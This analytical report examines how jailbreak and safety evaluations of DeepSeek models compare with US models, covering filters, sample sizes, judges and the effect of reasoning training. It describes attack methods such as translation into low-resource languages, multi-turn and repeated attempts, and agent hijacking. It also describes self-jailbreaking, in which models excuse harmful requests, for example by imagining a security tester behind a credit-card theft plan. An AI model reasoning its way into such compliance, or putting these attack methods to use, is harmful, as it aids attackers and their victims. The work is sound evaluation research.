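| Unsafe under jailbreak | Weights alone | With the filter | Reduction from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 85.9% | 4.3% | 81.6 points |
| V3 | 36.4% | 2.3% | 34.1 points |
| R1's deficit | 49.5 points | 2.0 points | |

Imagine a tester who compares R1's bare weights with V3 behind its filter, much as outside testers compared R1's bare weights with US services. The tester would find a gap of 83.6 points. How much of it is due to the filter depends on the order in which one makes the two changes. Starting from filtered V3, one can remove the filter first and then replace V3 with R1:

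$$83.6 = \underbrace{34.1}_{\text{filter}} + \underbrace{49.5}_{\text{model}}$$

Or one can replace V3 with R1 first, while the filter is still running, and then remove the filter:

$$83.6 = \underbrace{2.0}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{81.6}_{\text{filter}}$$

The model accounts for 59% of the gap in the first calculation and 2% in the second. Both figures are correct, because a filter can only block what the model produces. A filter therefore makes a bigger difference to a model that produces more harmful answers, and the difference between models matters less once a filter is catching most of those answers. This means there is no fixed percentage of the gap that filters explain.

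Ratios give a steadier comparison. The filter cut R1's unsafe rate by a factor of 20 and V3's by a factor of 16. By this measure, the filter had a much larger effect than the choice of model, but R1's unsafe rate was still roughly twice V3's both without the filter (2.4 times) and with it (1.9 times).

A missing filter can make a model look far worse than a filtered rival, but it can't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3 when neither had one. DeepSeek concludes from the same table that open models have more trouble with jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk control system. Yet V3 without a filter was only six points worse than GPT-4o, which DeepSeek tested as a complete service. Only R1 without a filter scored far from the rest, and that must have something to do with how DeepSeek trained it.

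### What the filter does to the answers

Under jailbreaks, the filter reduced R1's unsafe answers to 4.3%, mostly by rejecting requests. R1 with the filter rejected 87.3% of requests and gave safe, informative answers to 8.4%, compared with 12.2% without the filter. Refusals replaced unsafe answers and a few safe ones. By contrast, V3 with the same filter still gave safe answers to about half the requests.

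Rejecting a harmful request may be no loss to anyone, so the filter's drawback depends on how many harmless requests it also blocks. DeepSeek doesn't report this. Turning the filter on raised R1's rejection rate on the plain in-house questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, but DeepSeek had written those questions to be risky, so the increase doesn't show how often the filter blocks harmless requests. XSTest, one of DeepSeek's public benchmarks, does check for needless refusals, and XSTest results with the filter on and off would have measured the drawback directly.

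In another test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1's score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% with the filter, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. The scoring rewards rejection so heavily that a system that rejected every question would score 80%, higher than GPT-4o or either DeepSeek model without the filter.

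The filter may also work less well against outside attackers. DeepSeek built the filter, wrote the questions and assembled the jailbreak templates, so its keyword list may suit its own questions unusually well. With the filter on, both models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions, perhaps because the long jailbreak texts contained more of the listed keywords. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to avoid it, and the supplement includes no test of this.

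The 85.9% for bare R1 is easier to believe. DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate it, and it is close to what CAISI found for R1-0528. But comparing it with the 12.1% for o1 still compares a model alone with a complete service, because DeepSeek tested other developers' models with any filters they had. The supplement has no figure for o1 or Claude alone. Only the comparison between R1 and V3 holds the filter constant.

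### How CAISI set up its tests

For the tests of safeguards and agent hijacking in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI queried GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus through cloud services, with the same system-level safeguards the public gets, including any classifiers the developer had set up for particular subjects. It downloaded the weights of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers without adding a filter. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own APIs might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

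So the mismatch is real, at least in the 2026 tests, and CAISI discloses it. CAISI also had the means to measure how much it mattered, because the capability tests in the same report used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Running the jailbreak tests on those versions as well would have shown how the US models perform without their filters, but CAISI reports safeguard results only for the public configuration.

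It is less certain that the 2025 evaluation, the source of the 94% and 8%, followed the same rules. NIST's announcement does not mention filters. Ticong reports that CAISI assessed the models "on locally run weights rather than vendor APIs". This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4. CAISI most likely tested those three through their developers' services, with the usual filters on. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in 2026, it again hosted the weights itself, which suggests that this is its standard practice.

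### Who uses the bare weights

CAISI says it left the filters off to match what people get when they host the model themselves. Many people download the weights, and NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Others use the models through outside hosting companies, which decide for themselves whether to add a filter. Ticong reports 97.5 million queries to V3.1 in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such hosts. DeepSeek advises developers who deploy R1 to build something like its risk control system, and Hartford gives similar advice, but neither can enforce it.

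Someone who wants to misuse the model will also choose the version without a filter. They can even remove the refusals from the weights, so CAISI treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

CAISI's set-up is reasonable for estimating risk, because a person looking for help with an attack can choose between DeepSeek's bare weights and a filtered US service. But the comparison is poor evidence about why the models differ, since it doesn't separate the effects of the model's training from those of the filter.

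Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API instead of using bare weights, and their attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time. CAISI's choice to host the weights itself therefore can't explain this result. Struppek and colleagues don't say whether the risk control system was running. If it was, it stopped almost nothing, and the 4.3% in DeepSeek's supplement is a poor guide to how well the filter stops attacks by outsiders. If it wasn't, developers who paid for DeepSeek's own service were getting little more protection than people who downloaded the weights.

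US services with filters can also be jailbroken. *AI Security Leaderboard* found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, for some of the seven hosted models it tested.

### gpt-oss as a reference model

OpenAI's gpt-oss makes a fairer comparison with DeepSeek's models than GPT-5 does, because OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. A tester can run gpt-oss and a DeepSeek model on the same machines with no filter around either, so any difference in refusals must come from the models. Both also reason before answering. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests, and those refusals come with every download, though an adversary could disable some of them. The comparison is still imperfect because the gpt-oss models are much smaller than R1, and any difference could still come from any part of the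 training.

CAISI's four US reference models included gpt-oss, an open model, although Hartford complains that CAISI "didn't compare to other open models". If the 8% average includes gpt-oss, the lack of a filter cannot fully explain R1-0528's 94%. Hartford also calls the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no figures.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the larger model's rate of unsafe responses by only 3.3 percentage points and lowered V4 Pro's. These results don't show that V4 Pro is safer, since a model that already gives many unsafe answers to plain requests has less room to get worse. R1 and V3 showed the same drop behind DeepSeek's filter, but CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed with no filter running, so V4 Pro's drop isn't clear evidence of a filter.

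Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of open-weight models. It tested eight models with 1,024 single-message attacks each, and also with attacks spread over several messages.

| Model | Developer | Success, one message | Success, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
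| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |

Attacks using a single message succeeded nearly three times as often against V3.1 as against gpt-oss-20b, and attacks using several messages succeeded twice as often. Both models have open weights, and the gap between them is substantial, but it is much smaller than the twelvefold difference in CAISI's jailbreak results. It may be smaller partly because Cisco used different attacks. Chang and colleagues also warn that their judge, a language model, counted some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures. They tested the models as black boxes, without being told what guardrails might be in place, so the models probably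 ran without filters, but this is not certain.

V3.1 did not do consistently worse than other Western open-weight models. Mistral's model did worse than V3.1 on both single-message and multi-message attacks. Meta's did slightly better than V3.1 on single-message attacks but worse on multi-message ones.

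## How prompts, attacks, judges and sample size shape the gap

Even when two models both run without filters, the gap between their scores depends on how the test is set up. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack gets a certain kind of answer to a certain population of requests. First, the two probabilities must describe the same thing. A doctor learns little from comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part. Second, the requests and the judge must measure those probabilities accurately.

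Testers usually treat every model alike within a study, but their methods usually differ between studies. R1-0528 complied with 94% of CAISI's jailbroken requests but only 39.6% of those in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from an evaluation project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The two tests used different requests, attacks and judges.

### Sample size

Cisco's ranking rests on 50 requests per model. If those 50 are a random sample of the harmful requests someone might make, the model's true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than its score. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a model that failed on all 50, the lower end $L$ is the rate at which 50 failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

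$$L^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

The same method gives intervals for the other models. The last column shows the probability, from Fisher's exact test, that two equally weak models would differ at least this much by chance alone.

| Model | Jailbroken requests | 95% interval | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 of 50 | 93–100% | |
| Llama 3.1 | 48 of 50 | 86–99.5% | 0.49 |
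| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 73–94% | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 23–51% | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 15–40% | below 0.001 |

The attack failed on only two of the 100 requests sent to R1 and Llama 3.1, and both failures were on Llama. If the models were equally weak, the chance of that would be 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.25. Both failures landing on R1 would be just as extreme, so the p-value is twice that, or 0.49. Cisco's data therefore can't show that R1 is weaker than Llama 3.1, though they do show that it is weaker than o1-preview and Claude. The result for GPT-4o is borderline, because the usual correction for making four comparisons, each of which could give a false alarm, raises its p-value to about 0.05.

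A small sample doesn't bias the gap in either direction, but it makes small gaps hard to tell from chance. With 150 requests per model and the same failure rates of 100% and 96%, R1 would have failed on 150 and Llama on 144, and the p-value would have dropped to 0.03. CAISI used 30 requests in its 2026 test of malicious cyber queries. At that size, if one model complies with none, another has to comply with at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A gap as wide as 94% against 8% would be clear even with 30 requests.

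### One attack or many

Testers who have several attacks must decide how to combine the results. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ works on request $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ requests, a tester can report the success rate of the best single attack, or the share of requests on which any attack worked:

$$\text{best single attack} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ia} \qquad\qquad \text{any success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s_{ia}$$

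Suppose a model is tested on ten requests with three attacks. One attack works on requests 1 to 4, another on 3 to 6, and the last on 6 to 8. The best single attack succeeds on 40% of requests. But at least one attack works on each of requests 1 to 8, so the "any success" rate for the same answers is 80%.

CAISI's 2026 safeguard tests used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, while Cisco counted a prompt as a success if any jailbreak attempt worked. SecurityWeek wrongly reported that every attempt on R1 had succeeded.

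Counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works can widen or narrow the gap between two models, depending on the number of tries. If each of $K$ independent tries works with probability $p$, the success rate is $1-(1-p)^K$. When a single try works half the time on one model and a tenth of the time on another, the gap is 40 percentage points with one try, about 56 with five, and about 12 with twenty.

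| Tries per request | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 56 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 35 points |
| 30 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

As an attack gets stronger, the attack success rate at first rises faster for the weaker model, and the gap grows. Once that rate can rise no further, the stronger model's rate approaches it, and a fivefold difference in resistance nearly disappears from the results. Cisco's attack may have been strong enough to have this effect on R1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. If so, Cisco's chart understates the differences among them.

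*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general reason to distrust such results. If an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single success or failure shifts the odds between "safe" and "unsafe" by a factor of nine. If it works 90% of the time on both, the result doesn't shift the odds at all. A high success rate can mean that the attack was too strong to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

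The ranking of models can change with the attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used HarmBench to test five R1-Distill models and four older GPT models. The largest R1-Distill model tested, with 32 billion parameters, complied with 40% of direct requests, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. Under a version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the method Cisco's algorithm was meant to improve on, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse, complying with 57.7% of requests compared with 52.8% for the R1-Distill model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that models far apart on direct requests were closer together under attack.

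With enough effort, attackers may break every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, so a test that recorded only whether any attack succeeded would have given all 13 the same result, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

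Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would have raised the average to almost 100%. But some tasks were much harder than others and stayed hard. Repetition can still matter a great deal, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, which complied with none when each was tried once. After 100 tries each, half of the requests had produced at least one answer that the strictest judge rated harmful.

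The size of the gap also depends on where the attacks come from. According to the same CAISI post, the best existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack its staff built specifically for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In the contest, attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testing with attacks developed on weak models will therefore tend to show a wider gap than testing with attacks developed on strong ones. Public jailbreaks probably widen the gap, because US developers have had time to train against them.

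Choosing the best of many attacks has a smaller effect in the other direction. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10% on some model. In a test with 30 requests, the highest-scoring jailbreak would succeed about 22% of the time on average if the results were independent. A model that already fails 94% of the time has little room for its measured failure rate to rise, so the procedure makes the weak model look better by comparison. CAISI avoided this problem in its 2026 hijacking tests by choosing each attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. CAISI doesn't mention doing the same for jailbreaks.

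### Which requests are in the test

One way to check DeepSeek's copyright explanation for R1's HarmBench score is to compare R1 with o1. Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 65% of requests and o1 to 16%, or about 260 and 64 of the 400 text requests. Suppose, as the most generous case for DeepSeek, that R1 failed all 100 copyright requests and o1 failed none. On the other 300, the gap would be

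$$\frac{260-100}{300} - \frac{64}{300} \approx 0.53 - 0.21 = 0.32$$

So copyright can explain at most 17 of the 49 points between the two models.

Studies that seem to have left copyright out also found substantial failure rates. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reported a 30% failure rate for R1 on direct requests from six HarmBench categories. The *FlagEval Findings Report* used 120 new requests in the style of HarmBench, 20 for each of six categories. R1-0528 complied with 30% of them, V3.1 with 28.3%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open-weight reasoning model from Microsoft, with 7.5%.

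Whether Cisco's test included copyright requests makes no difference to R1's score, because R1 failed on every request and would have had a 100% failure rate on any subset, but it could affect the other models' scores. Cisco says its sample covered six categories, while HarmBench has seven, and doesn't name the missing one. A random draw of 50 requests from the full set would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing no copyright requests, so either Cisco left them out on purpose or the missing category is a different one.

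Whether copyright requests hurt DeepSeek's results depends on the judge. HarmBench's method checks whether the answer reproduces the protected text. By that standard, Wu and colleagues found no copyright violations from four of the five R1-Distill models and almost none from the smallest, while an early version of GPT-4 had a violation rate of 11%. Including copyright requests therefore lowered DeepSeek's overall failure rate relative to GPT-4's. On HarmBench's standard requests, the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had a failure rate of 48%, compared with 25% for GPT-4 Turbo. R1 may have lost points on copyright in DeepSeek's own test because GPT-4o, the judge, applied a different standard. For example, a model that wrote inaccurate song lyrics might fail under GPT-4o but pass HarmBench's check. The R1-Distill models may also have memorised less text than R1, which is far larger.

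The mix of requests matters beyond copyright. R1-0528's rates in the six FlagEval categories ranged from 0% to 75%, so a tester could get nearly any result in that range by choosing among the categories.

Some supposedly harmful requests are also harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak study in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Such requests widen the gap between a permissive model and a cautious one without showing that the permissive model is more dangerous. CAISI's 2026 cyber requests are less prone to this problem because its staff gave each one a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

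### What the judge counts

The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every answer without one as a success. Other judges ask whether the answer would be of any use to the person who asked. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of scoring instructions, has a model rate how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. With $s$ for specificity, $c$ for convincingness, and $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

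$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

An answer that agrees to help but gets 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, while one that gets 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so they would count only the second answer. The phrase-matching program would count both.

Researchers used phrase matching and the StrongREJECT instructions to judge an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, and the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But the choice of judge changed the ranking of the attacks more than the ranking of the models. By average score, Vicuna was the weakest of the three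 models under every judge.

String matching can also undercount unsafe answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), which tested V3 and four US models, a string-matching program labelled less than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

DeepSeek replaced HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama model with 13 billion parameters, with GPT-4o because its staff found the original judge's results unreliable. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) gives some support for this, with an example in which the original judge marked an answer as harmful because the model responded positively, although the answer contained no usable plan. But according to the same paper, HarmBench's developers reported that their judge agreed with people about 5% more often than GPT-4 did. DeepSeek doesn't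 give R1's score under the original judge, so it is unclear whether the change helped or hurt R1. GPT-4o was also one of the models in DeepSeek's comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that model judges favour their own outputs. *Single Canonical Prompts* avoided this problem by using Claude to judge models from other companies.

Two judges can flag similar numbers of answers as unsafe but disagree about which ones. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) had two judges label the same 400 HarmBench answers. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 62 as unsafe and a DeepSeek-based judge flagged 49, but only 36 answers were on both lists.

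Judge errors distort a comparison when they affect one model more than another. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. They point to real cases, such as a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 that two judges often labeled harmful.

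If DeepSeek's model and the US models all had a true rate of 50%, a judge would have to wrongly flag at least 88% of DeepSeek's harmless answers and miss at least 84% of the US models' harmful ones to produce scores of 94% and 8%. No reasonable judge makes that many mistakes, but judging errors could more easily explain smaller gaps. Cisco's later comparison of open-weight models reported rates of 18% for V3.1 and 6% for gpt-oss-20b under single-message attacks. A judge that wrongly flagged about one in eight of V3.1's harmless answers, and made no mistakes about gpt-oss-20b, could have created that difference.

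CAISI's 2026 tests measured compliance and useful detail separately, using the share of answers that "fully" complied and how many of the keywords relevant to the request each answer contained. NIST's 2025 summary gives only the share of requests to which R1-0528 "responded", so the 94% may include some vague answers. A stricter judge wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, though. Borderline answers made up a much larger share of o3-mini's unsafe answers than of the DeepSeek model's, so ignoring them would have widened the gap that Arrieta and colleagues found.

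### The reference models and Hartford's objections

The remaining choice is which models to compare with DeepSeek's. Hartford's main criticism of CAISI's 2025 evaluation is that it left out other open models, such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon, as well as older US models. Hartford also accuses CAISI of using secret benchmarks to serve a political aim.

The complaint about open models is partly right, since gpt-oss was the only one of the four US models with open weights. Adding Llama or Mistral would probably have made DeepSeek look less unusual, because Llama 3.1 came close to R1 in Cisco's first test and Mistral's model did worse than V3.1 in the later one. Other open models would have made DeepSeek look worse. Under jailbreaks, Phi-4-reasoning-plus complied with 2.1% of FlagEval's requests, compared with 39.6% for R1-0528. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025),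 V3 scored 67% on multiple-choice questions about discrimination, almost 20 points behind the much smaller Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. Recognising discriminatory content is, however, a different skill from refusing a request.

Hartford's objection applies more strongly to CAISI's July 2026 report, because its safeguard tests included no US open-weight models. They compared three Chinese open-weight models with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

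Comparing DeepSeek's models with older US models would have made the gap look smaller only if CAISI had gone back far enough. GPT-3.5 may have been worse than the DeepSeek model that Arrieta and colleagues tested, but GPT-4 was better. Wu and colleagues found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused direct requests far more reliably than the R1-Distill models of January 2025. Such comparisons help show whether DeepSeek was going through an early stage that US developers had already passed, but they matter less to someone choosing a model now.

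NIST says CAISI used both public and private benchmarks. Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training on them. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro's capabilities in 2026, the model did about as well as GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but only about as well as the older GPT-5 on CAISI's own selection, which included non-public tests. CAISI says it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand. Still, Hartford has a point about safeguard tests, because outsiders can't check whether private requests are truly harmful. That kind of check exposed the dating-app question.

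In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary frames the evaluation politically, as one of "American vs. adversary AI". But Hartford doesn't dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned US ones. FlagEval, testing from Beijing, also found a gap: R1-0528 complied with four times as many direct harmful requests as Microsoft's open-weight model.

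## The case that reasoning training weakened refusals

V3 and R1 share a base model, so any difference in how often they refuse must come from later training. The largest difference in that training is that R1 had far more reasoning training. V3 was also trained on some reasoning data, which should make the two models more alike, so a gap between their refusal rates may understate the effect of reasoning training.

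### R1 against V3

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compares the two models on 200 direct requests from six HarmBench categories, alongside two much smaller open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Llama Guard judged the responses.

| Subject | R1 | V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 46.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
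| Misinformation | 58.8% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Illegal activity | 12.1% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| General harm | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| All 200 requests | 30.0% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

The 12-point gap between R1 and V3 is too wide to be chance, but half of it comes from one subject. The percentages imply that 28 of the requests concerned chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and that R1 failed on 13 of these and V3 on one. On the other 172 requests, R1 failed 27% of the time and V3 20%, a difference that could be chance. V3 also did badly on misinformation and cybercrime, so R1's extra reasoning training cannot be the main reason for R1's failures there. R1 also writes a chain of thought before it answers, which V3 does not. If Llama Guard checked that reasoning as well as the answers, R1 had more opportunities to fail.

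The researchers then had R1 write jailbreaks, using four published ones as examples, and tried them on all four models. R1 failed on 72.5% of requests, V3 on 66.0%, Llama on 76.0% and Gemma on 73.0%. Gemma had failed on only one direct request in 200, but with the jailbreaks it failed about as often as R1. The 6.5-point difference between R1 and V3 could again be chance, whereas in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test R1's unsafe rate was more than twice V3's.

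*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for R1 and V3 on a wider range of tests, which also covered OpenAI's o3-mini. The table gives the share of unsafe responses or successful attacks.

| Test | Prompts | R1 | V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (AIR-Bench) | 5,694 | 48.4% | 61.2% | 29.9% |
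| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 92.6% | 85.4% | 19.1% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 50.4% | 17.8% | 4.6% |
| Phishing over several messages | 200 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 73.9% | 84.6% | 56.6% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 40.2% | 34.3% | 15.5% |

R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, by far the largest test, and on jailbreaks. It was less safe on cyberattacks and much less safe with the code tool. (The prompt injection row measures agent hijacking rather than refusals.) Reasoning training may weaken refusals most where a harmful request looks like the technical problems the model was rewarded for solving. The chemistry results in *Thoughtology* would fit that explanation, but its cybercrime results fit it less well, because the models were only 7.5 points apart.

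The comparison with o3-mini suggests that reasoning itself was not the cause, since o3-mini also reasons and did best in every row. It fully answered 92.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 96.0% for R1, so it did not do well simply by refusing everything. But OpenAI's filters may have contributed to its scores, as they did in Arrieta and colleagues' test of the same model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see o3-mini's full set of safety mechanisms.

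They also judged R1's chain of thought separately from its answers. In the code-tool test, 61.1% of the chains were unsafe, compared with 50.4% of the answers. The gap was about three points on AIR-Bench and on cyberattacks. In one case R1 listed ways to break into the United Nations' networks, noted that this was illegal, and then declined to help. A tester who reads only the answer would count that as a refusal, even though the user has seen the list.

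### How reasoning could weaken a refusal

The simplest proposed mechanism is overwriting, a form of catastrophic forgetting. If a network uses some of the same parameters to solve problems and to refuse requests, updates that improve its problem-solving can damage its refusals. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this overlap in open models. They found that neurons important for safe behaviour changed more during mathematics training than comparable neurons did.

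The overwriting explanation has to be adjusted for R1, because V3-Base had few refusals to lose. R1 could have learned refusals from the V3 data that DeepSeek reused in supervised fine-tuning, and later from the safety rewards in the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Between those stages, R1 went through 1,300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only reasoning problems. Those steps could have weakened the refusals learned from the V3 data, leaving the last 400 steps to rebuild them.

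Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe a second mechanism, in which reasoning models still recognise that a request is harmful but then reason their way to a benign reading of it. They asked one model for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. In its chain of thought, the model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the prompt gave no indication of this, and then helped. In other chains of thought, models assumed that the question was hypothetical or for a story.

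The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they got 95–99% right. The researchers also tested whether the excuses had any effect. They used a model's internal activity to estimate how inclined it was to comply and how harmful it represented the request to be. After an excusing sentence, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite that sentence without the excuse, both scores barely changed. Artificially raising the harmfulness signal after the excuse restored many refusals.

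Zhou and colleagues saw similar failures in R1 itself under jailbreaks. Sometimes it noted a danger and carried on, sometimes a disguised request misled it, and sometimes it never considered safety in its reasoning. When R1 concluded in its chain of thought that a request was unsafe, it refused. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes such failures to a reasoning pattern that prioritizes solving a query whether or not it is harmful.

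However, self-jailbreaking explains only some of the unsafe answers. Yong and Bach traced 20–60% of them to this kind of excuse, depending on the model.

The third proposal is that a model that reasons better may do more harm when it fails to refuse, because its answer is more useful. On AIR-Bench questions that both R1 and V3 answered unsafely, two scoring models rated R1's answers as more helpful. In the phishing test, where neither model ever held back, R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for its skill at manipulating the victim and V3 scored 2.17. More useful answers could make R1 more dangerous than V3 even if the two refused equally often. They can also raise R1's attack success rate, without any change in its refusals, if the judge counts an attack as successful only when the answer contains useful detail.

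### Harmless training, before and after

R1 and V3 differ in more than reasoning training, so the better evidence comes from experiments that take a finished assistant, train it on harmless problems and measure its refusals again. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with reasoning models that other groups had built from it by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) added models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both teams used about 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection, but with different judges.

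| Reasoning model | Training | Tester | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Supervised | Huang and colleagues | 16.7% | 60.4% |
| LIMO-32B | Supervised | Huang and colleagues | 16.7% | 29.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Supervised | Cho and colleagues | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised | Cho and colleagues | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Cho's 32B model | Reinforcement, mathematics | Cho and colleagues | 9.9% | 15.7% |
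| Cho's 7B model | Reinforcement, mathematics | Cho and colleagues | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| CodeR1-7B | Reinforcement, programming | Cho and colleagues | 14.3% | 14.9% |

Supervised reasoning training seriously weakened refusals. The two teams measured rises of 44 and 40 points for s1.1, which was trained on only about 1,000 examples. Yong and Bach searched those examples for phrases the model later used to excuse harmful requests, such as "hypothetical" and "maybe the user", and did not find them.

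Yan and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect. They fine-tuned eight open models on school mathematics problems and then on a control set that used the same problem texts but asked the model only to copy out earlier information. Harmful responses rose by about five points on average after the mathematics and did not change after the copying. The style of the reasoning mattered more than its length. The researchers had another model rewrite long worked solutions either to include shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess, or to remove them. All eight models became more harmful after training on the solutions with shortcuts, by about 15 points on average, and five of the eight became less harmful after training on the solutions without them.

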